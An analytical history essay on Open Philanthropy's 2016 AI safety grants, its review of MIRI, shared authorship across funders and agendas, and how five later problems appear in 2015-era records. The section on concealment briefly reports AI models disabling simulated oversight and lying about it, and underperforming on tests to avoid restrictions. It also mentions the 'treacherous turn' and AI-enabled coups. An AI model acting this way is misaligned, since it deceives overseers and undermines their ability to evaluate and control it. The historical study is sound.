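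But admitting doubts can be persuasive. Open Philanthropy wanted the support of AI researchers and had asked 35 of them for conversations, making a particular effort to reach sceptics. A sceptical researcher would probably rather deal with a funder who thought catastrophic accidents were unlikely than with one who predicted disaster, so the stated doubts do not prove that Karnofsky gave his real reasons. It is harder to see how the deferred topics could have served the same purpose, since hardly anyone would have trusted Open Philanthropy more because it had not yet looked into the moral standing of AI agents.

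The 2015 report is also useful evidence because it included most of the named problems before Open Philanthropy chose its priorities for 2016. Open Philanthropy did have a stake in the subject, since it was putting more than $1 million into FLI's programme at about the same time. But it had less need to defend a modest grant to someone else's competition than a major new priority.

The objection is a good one against using the posts to explain why Open Philanthropy made its choice, but it has little force against using them to show which problems the organisation had considered. Nobody can name a problem without having thought of it, whatever their motive for writing, so the organisation had considered each problem by the date the post naming it was published.

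A list of considered problems based on public writeups is more likely to be too short than too long. Karnofsky held his conversations with researchers in confidence and could not share everything behind his views. The list of core open problems was not public. Karnofsky mentioned early conversations about which kinds of misuse to worry about most, but did not report what anyone had suggested. Neither of the May posts discusses nuclear deterrence, although Amodei had called it possibly one of the most serious risks only nine months earlier and was still advising Open Philanthropy.

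## How Open Philanthropy's 2016 grants compare with its stated concerns

In May 2016 Karnofsky named misuse as one of the two kinds of AI risk with the highest stakes, and he was particularly interested in ways to reduce it. Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million in AI grants that year, none of them specifically for work on misuse. Whether this means misuse didn't worry Open Philanthropy much depends on what else it could have funded.

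### Eight grants

Karnofsky gives the $11 million figure in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. Six grants from 2016 add up to only $6.65 million, but his total also includes two that Open Philanthropy published in 2017, probably because he counted a grant once he and Tuna had approved it, before the paperwork. Those two bring the sum to $11.05 million, so the list below is probably close to complete.

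| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | March 2016 | $100,000 | General support |
| Robin Hanson, George Mason University | June 2016 | $264,525 over three years | Analysis of one kind of AI future |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch of an academic centre |
| MIRI | By September 2016 | $500,000 | General support |
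| Electronic Frontier Foundation | November 2016 | $199,000 | Preliminary work on policy questions |
| AI Impacts | December 2016 | $32,000 | General support |
| Future of Humanity Institute | March 2017 | $1,995,425 | General support |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | July 2017 | $2,400,000 over four years | Technical safety research |
| Total | | $11,046,500 | |

Hanson, an economist, planned a book about a future in which AI develops through the steady accumulation of ordinary software and no single group, firm or state controls it. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* lists $277,435, which includes $12,910 added in 2017 for teaching costs, so the table uses the original budget from Hanson's proposal, *AI As Software Broad Analysis*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, received its grant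 so that Peter Eckersley could start work on policy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016).

Only those two grants, 4% of the total, paid for a defined project. Recipients of the rest could largely choose their own problems. Half the money went to Russell's new centre at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy listed only topics that the centre "may focus on", such as learning people's values from text and video. Yoshua Bengio, who led the Montreal laboratory, had proposed some safety projects, but Open Philanthropy (2017) wanted him and his students to be free to pursue others.

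General support, which funds an organisation as a whole, is the hardest kind of grant to connect to a topic. The $100,000 for FLI could be mistaken for AI spending because FLI had just run the AI competition. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute — General Support* lists four planned activities: a news operation on global catastrophic risks, a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons, another AI safety conference, and travel to AI events. FLI expected to raise the conference money elsewhere. Of the other three activities, only the travel, at about $20,000, was entirely about AI. Open Philanthropy also hoped the grant would show how well FLI could work on subjects other than AI.

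### The MIRI review

Open Philanthropy knew quite well which problems its grant to MIRI would support, but doubted that they were the right ones. It explained its decision at unusual length because it and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for noteworthy recent results, preferably by newer staff, to gauge what an additional researcher might contribute. MIRI sent five results. Four were on logical uncertainty, and the fifth was on how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei) reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The remaining result, logical induction, was still confidential, so MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano.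 Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and then staff and advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on the self-reference problem that FLI was also paying Kumar to study. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that lets a proof system reason about its own proofs through any chosen number of layers, one for each future version of a self-updating program. Each extra layer requires a stronger mathematical assumption. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about 20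 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

The two advisors who read the paper were less sure that it mattered. One thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, in which case the problem would probably never arise. The other was also sceptical about the problem, but thought the work was about as promising as other safety research, such as FLI's proposals. Open Philanthropy examined few other grantees this closely, and the second advisor's comparison suggests that closer examination might have raised similar doubts about many of them.

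Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. It also concluded, more tentatively, that MIRI's original agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research. The advisors strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI's director, Soares (2016), agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be a system of logic, and that, by default, people would not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make such systems safe without that understanding, and how far basic research could change which kind of AI came first. He added that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't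 work, it probably won't work well either.

Soares also conceded that two of the papers were not very compelling on their own. One gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that respects the logical relations between them. The other gave a way to learn from patterns, such as how each digit seems to occur equally often in π. The interesting discovery, he wrote, was that the simple versions of the two methods didn't fit together, and trying to combine them led to logical induction. Reviewers who read each paper separately could easily miss this connection.

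### Why MIRI got the money anyway

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Because of its reservations, it instead gave $500,000, roughly a quarter of MIRI's annual budget.

Open Philanthropy gave that much partly because it didn't fully trust its own verdict. MIRI had worked on these problems for years when few others did, and it was hard to find people who were clearly qualified to judge the work. Christiano, the advisor who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also wanted the field to have a variety of approaches, with some researchers who expected standard methods to fail and tried to work out why. And MIRI had just started its machine learning agenda, which might turn out better, although there was hardly any work on it to review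 yet.

Other reasons had little to do with the research. MIRI had written about value alignment in depth as early as 2001, and Open Philanthropy's staff and advisors generally agreed that it deserved some money in recognition. MIRI's senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more of their time. However, Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on AI risk at all.

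Open Philanthropy thought one could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that would best signal its attitude. Because the grant's size was partly a message to other people, it is a poor measure of how much Open Philanthropy valued work on logical uncertainty.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The increase only partly reflected greater belief in MIRI's agenda. An outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively, which made Open Philanthropy think MIRI's work had a better chance of proving extremely valuable. But the balance of its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical. It was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly, since it had by then made several other AI grants.

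### What went to misuse

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what people's choices show about what they want. A shopper who buys apples when pears are on the next shelf at the same price probably prefers apples, but the purchase shows very little if the shop has sold out of pears. The inference assumes that the chooser had an alternative, knew about it and could afford it.

Any estimate of how much of Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant money went to work on misuse depends on how broadly one defines such work.

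| What counts as work on misuse | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Grants with misuse as their stated purpose | $0 | 0% |
| The Electronic Frontier Foundation grant | $199,000 | 2% |
| That grant plus Hanson and AI Impacts | $495,525 | 4% |
| Those three plus the Future of Humanity Institute | $2,490,950 | 23% |

The figure in the last row is certainly too high. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the Oxford institute to put £1 million of its £1.62 million into reserves and use the rest for new junior staff. The grant also notionally included an earlier biosecurity grant. Without the reserves, the share falls to about 11%, and most of that would still be for AI strategy in general. Berkeley, Montreal and MIRI, which did mainly technical research, received 77%.

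By any reasonable count, Open Philanthropy's 2016 grants did not match its stated concerns. If spending reliably showed what a funder cared about, we could conclude from the grants that Open Philanthropy cared far more about accidents than about misuse, even though Karnofsky's post gave them roughly equal weight.

### Was money the right thing to measure?

Spending is also a misleading measure of Open Philanthropy's concern about AI as a whole. In 2016 it recommended a little over $21 million for biosecurity, about $20 million for criminal justice reform and about $15 million for farm animal welfare. AI ranked last in spending among the four causes with full-time staff. But Karnofsky had announced a large commitment to AI that was mainly of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money.

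There is some evidence that he meant it. Dewey worked on AI full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, another senior staff member, both planned to give it significant time. In his plans for the year, Karnofsky declined to set a goal for scientific research partly because AI would take up the time of senior generalists. Open Philanthropy had less senior staff time to spare than money, so its use of that time shows at least as much about its priorities as its grants do.

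The AI grants would also rank differently by staff time than by money. Berkeley received 11 times as much as MIRI, but the MIRI grant involved twelve reviewers, 100 hours of Dewey's time and a day-long meeting. Open Philanthropy's account of the Berkeley grant mentions only discussions with Russell. Open Philanthropy published no breakdown of staff time by topic, so there is no comparable figure for the hours spent on misuse.

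### Whether there was anything to fund

Open Philanthropy may also have had few good options for funding work on misuse. It found most of these recipients through its own contacts and conversations, so nobody can count rejected applications as one could, in principle, for FLI. But it knew of no other group with a record comparable to the Future of Humanity Institute's on strategic questions about AI, and even the institute had relatively little experience with policy analysis.

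In his 2017 talk, Dewey said that technical research already fit within university departments of AI and machine learning, which had people with the right skills. Strategy work needed people who knew about geopolitics, governance and machine learning, and no academic field brought them together. He called Open Philanthropy's activities there "pretty scattered and experimental" and said it wasn't sure how to build the field.

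A funder can also help create new organizations, though. Open Philanthropy did this with the Berkeley centre, which Russell wouldn't have announced without substantial new funding. It could have tried the same with a centre on misuse, if it had found someone suitable to lead one. FLI had already put $1.5 million into Bostrom's policy centre, but that money went to the same circle of Oxford researchers that Open Philanthropy was about to support. This suggests that there were some potential recipients, but only a few.

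Even when good recipients are available, a funder may sensibly spend less on the problem it thinks is worse. Suppose it expects misuse to do twice as much harm as accidents, but thinks a million dollars would remove 3% of the risk of accidents and only 1% of the risk of misuse. The money would then do 50% more good if spent on accidents. Karnofsky feared premature regulation, so he may also have thought some grants on misuse would do harm. A funder's spending can at best show what it thinks a grant will achieve, which is different from how much it worries about the problem.

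### Building a field first

The large grants with no fixed topic make most sense as attempts to build a field. Open Philanthropy wanted the Berkeley centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it. Its one published forecast for the grant didn't mention solving any particular problem, but gave a 50% chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of its advisors would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation.

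This strategy explains why so few grants named a topic, but it doesn't explain as well why the technical side got so much more. Open Philanthropy had already chosen which field to build first, even if it left the problems within that field fairly open. The Berkeley centre's suggested topics were all about human values and how machines could learn them. Wellman was one of the centre's collaborators, yet none of the topics resembles his earlier project on market panics. Open Philanthropy also kept some control over the direction of research, telling readers that it would probably not renew Bengio's grant if he spent half or more of the money on work it didn't find promising.

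I think the shortage of recipients explains most of the gap, mainly because Dewey described it a year later as a problem Open Philanthropy still hadn't solved. But the eight grants don't rule out the possibility that Open Philanthropy had privately lost interest in misuse. They do show that, despite its stated concern about misuse, it was not yet supporting work on the problem nearly as much as technical research.

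General support can also fund work on a topic that nobody named at the time. Open Philanthropy's original account of its 2017 grant to the Future of Humanity Institute doesn't mention the institute's Governance of AI program, but Open Philanthropy later wrote that the grant had helped to fund part of it.

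## How far the funders' records are independent of the agendas

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisors whether MIRI's original agenda was likely to reduce the risks from advanced AI. All four (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei) also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, a competing agenda. The eight outside academics in the review only helped judge how much progress MIRI had made. The funders' records and the agendas therefore partly reflect the views of the same few people.

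### Why shared authors weaken the evidence

Two documents that name the same problem are better evidence than one, unless both copied it from the same source.

Suppose a historian thinks it equally likely that a problem worried many people in AI safety in 2015 or only a few. Suppose any document from the time had a 60% chance of listing the problem if it worried many people, and a 20% chance if it worried few. Finding one document that lists it should then raise the historian's confidence that many people were worried from 50% to 75%. Finding a second that lists it, by unconnected authors, should raise it to 90%. If the same people wrote both documents and just repeated themselves, the figure should stay at 75%.

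Silence works the same way, as the last column shows.

| How the second document relates to the first | Both list the problem: chance that it worried many | Neither lists it: chance that it worried few |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 80% |
| Repeats the first half the time | 80% | 72% |
| Always repeats the first | 75% | 67% |

One document is enough to prove that somebody had considered a problem, so overlap between the funders' records and the agendas doesn't affect that claim. It does affect claims about how widespread a concern was, and any claim that the whole field had missed something.

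### The same people in several roles

| Person | Agenda | FLI's competition | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Co-wrote *Research Priorities* | President of FLI | FLI received general support |
| Dewey | Co-wrote *Research Priorities* | Helped run it | Contractor, then programme officer |
| Russell | Co-wrote *Research Priorities* | Won $342,727 | Won $5,555,550 for the Berkeley centre |
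| Fallenstein | Co-wrote MIRI's first agenda | Won $250,000 | MIRI received $500,000 |
| Amodei | First author of *Concrete Problems* | Sat on the panel | Advisor |
| Steinhardt | Co-wrote *Concrete Problems* | Won a grant for a summer school | Advisor |
| Christiano | Co-wrote *Concrete Problems* | Won $50,000 | Advisor |
| Olah | Co-wrote *Concrete Problems* | None known | Advisor |

*Research Priorities* and FLI's call for proposals hardly count as two sources, so finding a problem in both is little better evidence than finding it in one. Tegmark and Dewey each contributed to both, and the call repeats the four computer science headings from *Research Priorities*, with their definitions, almost word for word.

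Dewey was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute when he helped Russell and colleagues write the priorities. Open Philanthropy paid him in 2015 to survey the field and later hired him as programme officer. Its later review of the FLI competition relied partly on Dewey's opinion of which projects were promising, so he was assessing the results of a competition he had helped to run. Open Philanthropy disclosed this at the top of the review, which is good practice, but the review is still not an outside opinion.

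Amodei, who worked at Baidu's AI laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2015, influenced Open Philanthropy's cause report of that August more than a casual reader would notice. In the footnotes, Open Philanthropy credits a conversation with him for the passage on government surveillance, and credits him for the remark that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not made weapons and social control a major focus. It adds that he approved the paragraph containing that remark. The remark therefore seems to rest largely on one person's view of the two organisations' work.

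The same report lists five research areas that Amodei and Steinhardt had recommended. Two of them were keeping machine learning reliable when its circumstances change and calibration, which means that a system's confidence in its predictions matches how often they are right. Open Philanthropy named both again when it explained which of FLI's funded directions it found most promising. In 2016 *Concrete Problems* covered both under distributional shift, one of its five problems. These three documents are not independent of each other, because Amodei and Steinhardt helped to produce all three, and both the cause report and *Concrete Problems* drew on a 2015 essay by Steinhardt.

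Christiano's case is odder because FLI's money helped pay for an agenda. *Concrete Problems* lists his FLI grant as a source of support in its acknowledgements, and one of its five problems, scalable oversight, covers much the same ground as his proposal. The grant and the agenda agree because Christiano worked on both.

*Concrete Problems* in turn thanks Karnofsky, Dewey and Nick Beckstead, all of Open Philanthropy, for helpful discussions. In a June 2016 post recommending the paper, Karnofsky called four of its authors "friends and technical advisors". He also recommended it to anyone who wanted to know what research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. Any later grant for one of the paper's five problems would therefore be weak evidence that a separate group had judged that problem important.

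MIRI's grant raises a similar difficulty. Open Philanthropy recorded it as general support, but MIRI (2016) announced it as money to study the questions in its own two agendas. Treating the grant as independent support for those questions would count MIRI's opinion twice and overlook the funder's serious doubts about the first agenda.

Even a third funder's documents might not provide an independent comparison. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of FLI's open letter. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's call in one of the foundation's own calls. The themes of the 2015 competition could therefore appear in a government document even if nobody in government had thought of them on their own.

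### Whose arguments moved Karnofsky

Karnofsky had more influence than anyone else on Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritize AI. His September 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describes how he came to support making AI a priority.

He first heard about AI risk in 2007, when people who later became part of effective altruism told him about MIRI's ideas. He found the subject fascinating but gave the ideas little weight because no impressive experts endorsed them. He assumed that the right experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. By 2012 he suspected the main one was that people might build AI "tools" that simply provide information for humans to act on, rather than the goal-pursuing "agents" MIRI worried about.

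After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues mostly had no particular objection to MIRI's concerns, but weren't interested or were afraid of looking unserious. He had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014 and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, only clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and saw no AI researcher make his argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference persuaded him that the strong hidden counterarguments he had imagined didn't exist.

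He gave other reasons too. Reinforcement learning had made it seem more likely that agents would be easier to build than tools. He had come to admire the reasoning of Carl Shulman, one of the people who had first told him about these ideas, and his opinion of staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had improved. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at that institute, and thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part.

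Most of the ideas in the funders' records came from MIRI, Bostrom's institute, Russell, and a conference that FLI organised. When Karnofsky agreed with the agendas in his May 2016 posts that alignment is a serious problem, he was largely agreeing with arguments he had heard from the agenda writers and their colleagues.

His agreement is still some evidence that the arguments were good, or at least that they could persuade a sceptic. He had criticised MIRI at length in public and spent years expecting someone to refute it before the arguments eventually persuaded him. But his agreement does little to show whether there were other problems that neither he nor the agenda writers had noticed.

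It is also unclear whom else Karnofsky could have asked. He concluded that no academic field had clear expertise on these risks, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom or the relevant MIRI staff. In a field that small, a funder seeking well-informed advice would almost inevitably get it from people who wrote agendas.

### The people outside the circle

FLI's competition reached well beyond the eight people in the table. About 300 people or groups applied, and most of them can't have helped write an agenda, since only a few dozen people are known to have contributed to one, even as commenters. Open Philanthropy reviewed the applications and found them "diverse both relative to each other and to previous work on AI safety". This judgment isn't wholly independent either, because Amodei helped Howie Lempel review the first-round proposals. But Amodei knew the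 earlier work well, so he was in a good position to notice what was different.

Of the 37 winners, Russell, Fallenstein, Christiano and Steinhardt each wrote or co-wrote one of the four agendas. In a footnote to the January 2015 version of their document, Russell and colleagues thank five other people who later led winning projects: Dietterich, Parkes, Roff, Rossi and Selman. Together, these nine are about a quarter of the winners. The real number may be higher, because the footnote ends with "many others". The count leaves out looser connections, such as Grace's project being based at MIRI and Bostrom running the institute where Dewey was a fellow.

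Attending the Puerto Rico conference is another kind of connection, and 13 of the 37 winners were in its group photograph. At least 15 winners were neither in the photograph nor documented as having a part in an agenda, and the true number is very likely higher because the two groups probably overlap. Most of the winning projects therefore came from people with no documented part in an agenda, and a good number of those people don't seem to have been at the conference either.

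Those people could still have taken their ideas from FLI's call, and they won grants only because a panel that included Amodei approved of their work. The lack of a personal connection makes a proposal more independent of the agendas, but how much more depends on the proposal's content.

### The closest thing to an independent witness

Steunebrink's proposal is one of the stronger candidates for independence, because he argues against an agenda. In his abstract on the Future of Life Institute's programme page, he rejects the kind of formal proof that Soares and Fallenstein wanted for self-improving systems. Someone merely repeating the agenda to win money would not have written that. The proposal is evidence that a person with quite different views also took the problem seriously, though not that he discovered it separately, since he had obviously read about it.

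Wellman's proposal on market panics is better evidence that people outside the circle were thinking about something new. The subject wasn't among FLI's sample topics, and his name isn't in the footnote to *Research Priorities*. He became a collaborator at Russell's Berkeley centre, but Open Philanthropy funded that centre more than a year after he applied to FLI. However, the conference programme had mentioned financial systems, so his choice of subject may not have been entirely independent.

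Parkes is a weaker witness than Wellman, because he had commented on *Research Priorities* and its authors may have left his problem out deliberately.

The five projects on robustness, failures and security are better evidence of a concern that extended beyond the people who wrote agendas than the five on learning what people want, whose leaders had closer connections to the agendas. Russell and Christiano, who led two of the projects on human values, also wrote agendas, and Amodei and colleagues cite Evans's research as part of the Future of Humanity Institute's work. In the robustness group, only Dietterich appears in the footnote. Liang was at Stanford, where Steinhardt was a doctoral student, but Ziebart, Li and Rubinstein have no comparable tie in these documents.

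Open Philanthropy's writeups are less independent, especially on technical problems, where the advisors who supplied the lists later wrote *Concrete Problems*. They are somewhat more independent on misuse and nuclear deterrence. Those concerns also came partly from Amodei, but the 2015 agendas had largely left them out.

The proposals from the more than 250 losing applicants would probably be better evidence than any of these sources. The panel had not selected them for agreeing with its idea of good safety research, and most of these applicants had probably never met Russell, Dewey or Amodei.

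## Five problems that became prominent later, traced through the record

A writer can make the funders of 2015 look wise or foolish by choosing which later problems to test them on, and starting from somebody else's list limits that freedom. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers eight groups of risk: criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and effects on people's autonomy.

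Three of the five problems traced here appear in it: learned goals that differ from the intended ones, systems that conceal failures or deceive, and harmful dynamics among interacting agents. The other two, which have no section of their own, are the use of AI by states for military advantage or political control, and the moral standing of AI systems. The funders' awareness of these two is easier to show, because Open Philanthropy had named both by August 2015.

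The list is also not fully independent of the record. Bengio, who chaired the report, led the Montreal laboratory that Open Philanthropy funded in 2017. Three winners of the 2015 competition, Russell, Dietterich and Conitzer, were among the report's senior advisers.

### Learned goals that differ from the intended ones

Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Bengio and colleagues use this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong general lesson from its training. The problem matters now because developers can't fully predict what training will produce, and an agent that has learned the wrong goal may pursue it as skilfully as it would the right one.

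Goal misspecification is a different problem, in which the goal people give a system is a poor stand-in for what they want. Most of the material on wrong goals in the funders' records concerns misspecification. In its 2015 cause report, Open Philanthropy located the danger in "the precise (but flawed) goal that the agent is programmed to pursue". The coin agent's reward wasn't flawed in that way. The agent got the reward for reaching the coin, but nothing in its training distinguished the coin from the place where it sat.

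Open Philanthropy came closer to this problem in one remark in its cause report, where it said its impression was that machine learning had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring appropriate goals or values. But it didn't explain how a system might learn the wrong ones.

The January 2015 priorities document contains the earliest clear wording of the problem. Russell and colleagues wanted to know whether a machine's "learned representations of high-level human concepts" would still work in situations very different from any it had met. They added that concepts a machine had learned reliably might help to define its tasks, so they had goals in mind too. This closely resembles the modern problem, but it leaves out the possibility that a system stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal, which people would probably be less likely to notice than a failure to recognize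 objects.

Liang's project summary, published by the Future of Life Institute, comes about as close. He worried about a self-driving system that does well on validation tests "but does not understand the human values underlying the desired outputs". Such a system has learned to produce the right answers for the wrong reasons, though Liang discussed prediction more than the pursuit of goals. Herd's "motivational drift" sounds more like the modern problem but is further from it, because it concerns motivations that change as a system keeps learning, whereas the coin agent could go wrong without changing after training.

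In May 2016 Karnofsky listed badly specified goals and failures to respond to a change of context as separate causes of accidents. In goal misgeneralisation, a change of context exposes a wrong goal that the system has learned. Karnofsky identified most of the elements of this problem but didn't connect them in this way.

### Systems that conceal failures or deceive

Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which AI models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Developers use such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and leading models can now often detect when someone is testing them.

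The idea predates the grants. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. Soares and Fallenstein also warned in their 2014 agenda that agents would by default have incentives to manipulate and deceive people.

The clearest early wording about hidden failures comes from a workshop that MIRI held on 4 and 5 June 2016, in a series it ran with the Future of Humanity Institute. According to the workshop's description on the Future of Life Institute's programme page, systems that can plan "may have incentives to conceal failures that would result in their being shut down". This is the modern problem, although the organisers were reasoning from theory and had no system that did this.

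Steunebrink, whose grant was for testing growing machines under pressure, was one of the 14 participants. His method would not work on a machine that hid its failures, but the page doesn't record whether anyone raised this with him.

None of the 37 project summaries describes an AI system that deceives its overseers. Weller came nearest when he suggested that AI agents might police other agents by "setting traps to catch misbehaving agents". A trap is most useful against an agent that behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching, though Weller didn't say so.

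In May 2016, Karnofsky wrote that a system could appear "safe" in testing and cause problems later. His example was a system that tampers with its own reward, which wasn't hiding anything during the tests. His concern is therefore different from today's worry about models that recognize tests, though the two are easy to confuse. A longer and more realistic test might have exposed the problem in his example, but a model that can recognize tests might pass that test too.

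### Many AI agents interacting

When several AI agents work together, one agent's error can spread to the others, and agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way. Bengio and colleagues also list conflict and collusion as risks. In one documented failure, agents mismanaged a shared resource because what benefited each agent harmed the group. Evidence from deployed systems was still limited when they wrote in February 2026, but they thought the risks might grow as multi-agent systems became more common.

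Governments have begun to treat the problem as a separate subject. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists "Multi-Agent Stability" as one of ten principles for managing risks from AI agents.

The 2015 portfolio covers the problem of interactions between AIs better than any of the other four. Parkes wanted rules and systems that would "promote beneficial outcomes when AIs interact with each other", which describes the modern problem in general terms. Wellman's project on market panics is a detailed case of it.

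Parkes's remedy, making harmful behavior unprofitable, suits agents that compete over a shared resource, but it would do less to stop errors from spreading among agents with the same goal. Bengio and colleagues describe a literature review in which a lead agent divides the question among several others. None of those agents gains from a mistake, so changing their incentives wouldn't keep one agent's error out of the finished review.

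The grantees kept discussing the subject in 2016. Wellman spoke about trading agents at MIRI's colloquium on 15 June, two days before a workshop there on "multi-agent dilemmas". The workshop's description included a warning against ignoring an agent's effects on other agents, with the example of a widely used spam filter that makes spammers change their messages and so changes the data it receives. This problem is real, but it involves one AI system and many people.

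Two papers on the Future of Life Institute's list of results have a similar limit. Andrew Critch studied when programs that can reason about each other's code will cooperate, and Jan Leike and colleagues studied how idealized agents can learn to predict one another. Both papers are about how ideal reasoners should treat each other, so we can learn little from them about how a mistake spreads through a team of imperfect ones.

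Russell and colleagues recommended research on correlations between the behavior of different AI systems. The recommendation was about how one agent should make decisions when others reason the way it does, although today it looks like a warning about agents that share a model and fail together.

### Military advantage and political control

Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that AI able to replace these people could let a small group seize power without them. Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated attackers are already using AI in cyber operations.

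Davidson and Hadshar both belonged to the writing group for Bengio's report, so some of its writers had thought about coups even though it has no section on them. The 2026 edition had a narrower scope than the previous one and also dropped bias and privacy. In a foreword, India's minister for information technology says that the 2026 edition covers concentration of power, but the subject doesn't appear in any of its headings.

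In January 2015 Russell and colleagues asked whether autonomous weapons would become "the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists". This is the earliest clear wording of the modern problem in the record, though it covers only weapons. That August Open Philanthropy wrote more broadly that AI could be "weaponized or used for social control". It also asked how far methods from nuclear weapons policy might apply to AI, and how large the risk of misuse was compared with the risk of losing control. These passages contain the modern problem in general form, but not the most important argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, that rulers might stop needing other people's cooperation.

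The FLI grants add less to the record. Bostrom mentioned "irresponsible governments" in the summary of his project for a policy centre, and the centre later held a workshop on policies for responsible AI development. Its topics included international governance and surveillance, and in one exercise participants looked for weak points in global security. Open Philanthropy partnered on another session, about ideas for large funders, so the workshop isn't independent evidence of what each funder's circle was thinking.

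The Future of Life Institute's list of grantees' talks also includes talks Russell gave to the US National Intelligence Council in January 2016 and, two months later, at IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. The talks were called "Some thoughts on the future" and "The long-term future of (artificial) intelligence", and he gave talks with the same titles at a university and a physics laboratory, so they are weak evidence that he was worried about what governments might do with AI.

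### The moral standing of AI systems

In April 2025 Anthropic's *Exploring Model Welfare* announced a research programme on whether the welfare of AI systems might deserve moral consideration. That August the company let two of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, largely as part of this work. Bengio and colleagues point out that people who become attached to AI systems may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons, so the question could affect safety even if no AI system feels anything.

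The earliest wording of this problem in the funders' records is Open Philanthropy's phrase from August 2015, "the legal and moral standing of advanced artificial intelligence agents". The phrase names the modern problem exactly but gives no detail. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* goes slightly further, with a remark about harm to simulated entities, but the published version is dated January 2016.

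In his project on liability, Asaro planned to study whether artificial systems could be moral agents, which means they could be responsible for what they do. Moral agency differs from moral standing, which something has if others can wrong it. A newborn baby, for example, has moral standing but isn't responsible for anything. Asaro was asking whom to hold responsible when a machine does harm, which is a different question from Anthropic's, whether people can harm the machine.

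In March 2016 he presented a paper from the project, *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, at a Stanford symposium called "Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents". Someone searching the grantees' work for early signs of concern about AI welfare would probably notice the symposium's title, but the paper's title refers to liability.

### The five problems side by side

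In the table below, "stated" means a text describes the modern problem, at least in general terms or in part. "Named" means it mentions the topic without explaining what could go wrong, and "similar" means it describes a related but different problem. The column on workshops and papers relies on titles and FLI's published descriptions.

| Problem | Agendas | FLI portfolio | Grantees' workshops and papers | Open Philanthropy's writeups |
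|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned goals differ from intended ones | Similar (Russell and colleagues) | Similar (Liang, Herd) | Similar (MIRI workshop on preferences) | Similar (2015 and 2016) |
| Systems conceal failures or deceive | Stated (both of MIRI's) | Similar (Weller) | Stated (MIRI workshop on robustness) | Similar (2016) |
| Interacting agents cause harm | Similar (Russell and colleagues) | Stated (Parkes, Wellman) | Stated (Wellman's talks) | Similar (Flash Crash, 2015) |
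| States use AI for military advantage or political control | Stated (Russell and colleagues) | Named (Bostrom) | Named (workshop on policy) | Stated (2015 and 2016) |
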